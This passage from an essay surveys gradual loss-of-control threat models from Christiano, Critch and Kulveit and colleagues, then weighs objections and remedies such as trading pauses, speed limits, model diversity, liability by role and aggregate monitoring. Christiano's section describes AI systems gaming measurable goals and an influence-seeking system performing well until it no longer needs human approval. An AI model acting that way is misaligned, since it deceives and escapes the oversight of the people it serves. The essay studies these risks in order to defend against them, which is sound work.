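Other accounts describe a loss of control that could take years or decades. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the fact that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. A police force may want to prevent burglary, but it can measure only the burglaries that people report. Suppose there are 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60 per cent. An AI system could cut the reported number from 600 to 480 by preventing 200 burglaries. It could also reach 480 by making reporting so tedious that only 48 per cent of victims do it.

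People can correct this at first, for instance by surveying victims. Christiano expects correction to get harder as AI systems take over more of society and people understand less of what those systems do. People would then use other AI systems to improve the measures, but those systems would also pursue something measurable. Companies, police forces and governments could all appear to be doing well while people gradually lost the ability to steer them.

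Christiano describes a second, more sudden failure. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well until it no longer depends on human approval. If many such systems were in use, a war or a serious cyberattack could cause some to fail, and their failure could cause others to fail. This is a weaker example of harm without an adversary, because some of the systems would have been working against people all along.

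*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) focuses on competition. In its main story, companies adopt AI tools that take over the work of managers, and companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, because human-run companies are too slow. They eventually form a "production web" that can run without people and uses up resources that people need, such as farmland and drinking water.

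Critch then changes the details, so that in one version AI replaces engineers before managers, and in another banks automate to keep up and governments demand better reports. The outcome is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever automates next. He calls this kind of process "robust", because it continues if one participant drops out, and "agent-agnostic", because it does not depend on who takes which step. This resembles a decentralised threat, except that the participants are ordinary businesses.

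Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why the economy and the state serve people at all. Part of their answer is that both depend on people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could remove this dependence in several steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, and competitors that refuse to do so lose business.
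2. People earn less, so companies have less reason to produce what they want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and need fewer people to enforce the law, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the first three steps harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the third step to states that can ignore their citizens because they live on oil revenue. People might still be rich at the end but have little say in what happens. In a worse version, they could no longer afford land, energy or food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event behind it.

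The five accounts predict different things, so different observations would support them.

| Account | What would suggest that it is happening |
|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Agents that behave well alone cause harm when tested together |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Networks of agents complete tasks that none of their members can |
| Christiano | Official figures improve while independent checks of the same things do not |
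| Critch | Automated companies trade mainly with one another, and countries relax their rules to attract them |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Workers' share of income falls, while AI systems make more major business decisions and spend more money unsupervised |

### Whether institutions would correct the harm

Societies have often restrained harmful industries through laws, strikes and boycotts. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual catastrophe, such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. But he warns that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause major conflict, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

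These accounts do include some resistance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and protest at length, but argue that each remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, people keep their incomes but depend on a state that no longer relies on them. Christiano similarly expects countries that slow down unilaterally to fall behind economically and militarily.

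The aftermath of the Flash Crash partly supports Jedlička's objection. The SEC approved new trading halts the following month, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). But the crash was sudden and obvious, and almost everyone in the market wanted to prevent another. During an economic boom, many people might not notice a slow loss of influence, and some would benefit from it and oppose any correction. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that these outcomes are inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect institutions to act in time.

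### Whether "no adversary" hides somebody's decision

Describing harm as the product of a system can excuse the people who built it. Waddell & Reed chose a program that ignored the price, and Sarao chose to place false orders. In Critch's story, each company decides to hand over its management, and each government decides to relax its rules.

Critch accepts that one can describe the same events through individual decisions or through the process that shaped them, and he considers remedies for both necessary. One can judge which matters more by asking what would have happened if one participant had behaved better. If a company would have lost its customers to a careless competitor by being careful, correcting that one company achieves little, though its managers may still deserve blame. If only a few companies make the AI tools that everyone uses, changing their decisions could change the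 outcome.

A related objection is that shareholders need water and farmland like everyone else, so it is unclear why automated companies that really served them would destroy these resources. One answer is that a company acting alone cannot save a shared resource that its competitors are using up. But the shareholders could still support laws that bind every company. Critch's story avoids this objection partly by assuming that nobody fully understands the goals of the companies' AI systems. The story therefore depends on badly designed goals as well as on competition, and better-designed AI systems would remove part of the danger.

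### Whether anyone can test these accounts

The accounts in which harm builds slowly are hard to disprove. Christiano expects people to be "getting richer for a while", so prosperity does not count against his account, and a recession could fit it too. Critch supports his story mainly by suggesting that readers will find it easy to imagine. In 2024 he gave a personal estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, but he did not derive it from a tested model.

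Kulveit and colleagues answer this objection best, because they propose things to measure. They cite data showing that workers' share of American income stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century, so on that measure the process had not visibly begun. One could test the political part of their argument by checking whether governments that collect less tax from wages become less responsive to voters. If those governments do not, the comparison with oil states fails.

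Some indicators may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple economic model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If the model is right, rising wages don't rule out a later collapse. Accounts of faster harm are much easier to test, because researchers can put many agents in a simulated market or laboratory and see what happens.

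### Automatic pauses and limits on speed

An automatic pause gives people time to check whether something is wrong. After the Flash Crash, the SEC's new rules stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. Operators could do the same for agents, for instance by suspending automatic payments when their total rises far above normal.

A pause can be too short. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a regulatory advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might not be enough after important news. Pausing one part of a system can also disrupt another. Traders find it hard to value a fund when trading in some of the shares it holds has been halted. In August 2015, despite the reforms of 2010, many funds traded far from the value of the shares they held.

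Pauses do little against slow harm. A loss of 1 per cent a week would never trigger a pause set for a 10 per cent change in five minutes, but after a year it would add up to about 41 per cent (1 − 0.99^52). Hospitals and power grids are also much harder to pause than stock exchanges.

Limits on speed and volume act earlier, by weakening the reactions that turn a small disturbance into a large one. Suppose each automated sale leads other programs to make an average of g further sales. If g is below 1, one original sale eventually produces:

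total sales = 1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

With g at 0.9, the total is 10 sales. Reducing g to 0.8 cuts the total to 5, so a modest limit can halve the effect. If g reaches 1, the selling continues until buyers return or someone stops it.

Waddell & Reed's program was limited to 9 per cent of trading, so the amount it could trade grew as trading volume rose. A fixed maximum per minute would have prevented this. An operator can get round a fixed limit by dividing its agents among many accounts, so the limit has to apply to the operator as a whole. The limit may also slow agents that are trying to repair the damage.

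Governments could try to limit AI's influence over longer periods too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI and restricting the assets that AI systems may own. They expect these measures to be mostly temporary fixes. The more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. In one of Critch's stories, strict countries either relax their regulations or lose importance, so such limits would need wide international agreement.

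### Diversity of models

Shared flaws would help a defender against a hostile swarm, but they are dangerous when every bank uses the same AI model, because the public depends on the systems that would fail together.

Suppose each AI model has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that disables every bank using it. If all the banks use the same model, that is also the chance that they all fail together. If they are divided equally among five models with independent faults, the chance that at least one group fails rises to about 5 per cent, but each group contains only a fifth of the banks. The chance that all five groups fail in the same year is 1 in 10 billion (0.01^5). Using several models replaces a rare disaster with more frequent but smaller failures, from which the other banks can help customers recover.

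Real faults are not fully independent. Developers train models on much of the same text, sometimes including other models' output, and may run them in the same data centres. Diversity also does not prevent systems from reacting badly to one another. In 2010 the fund manager and the high-frequency traders used different programs with different purposes, and the crash came from how these programs interacted.

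### Liability by role

Ordinary lawsuits work poorly when thousands of companies each contribute a little to the harm. Suppose a payment network fails if it receives more than 1 million requests a minute, and the agents of 1,500 companies each send it 1,000 in the same minute. If any one company had sent nothing, the network would still have received 1,499,000 requests and failed. A court that asked whether the failure would have happened without a particular company would clear all 1,500.

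A law could avoid this by giving each role a duty in advance. The network's operator would have to reject excess requests, and each company would have to keep its agents within an agreed limit. A victim could then claim compensation from whoever neglected their duty, without showing who caused the overload. Similarly, tkgilbert, one of Critch's commenters, explains such failures by looking at roles in a market before looking at particular firms.

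Liability by role fails if nobody foresaw the necessary duty, or if companies move to countries without such a law. It also requires a harm that the law recognises. In Critch's story, the automated companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, so courts that judge competition by its benefits to consumers find no case against them until it is too late. A duty to preserve human control would be much harder to define than a limit on requests.

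### Monitoring totals

An overload of this kind is visible only in the total, like an attack divided among many victims. A regulator would need reports from all 1,500 companies, or from the network's operator, before the requests reached the limit.

Collecting such data can take years. After the Flash Crash, the SEC announced in July 2012 that it would build a single record of trading across American markets, but the project was still facing delays in April 2015. No regulator covers all the industries in which AI agents work. A government could start where many agents interact, such as payment systems, cloud providers and markets where agents hire one another.

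If regulators reward companies for reporting a low total, companies can lower the total without reducing the danger, as in Christiano's account. For example, a company told to reduce the number of decisions AI makes alone could have an employee approve hundreds an hour without reading them. Regulators could check for this by inserting a few deliberately bad decisions and counting how many the employee rejects.
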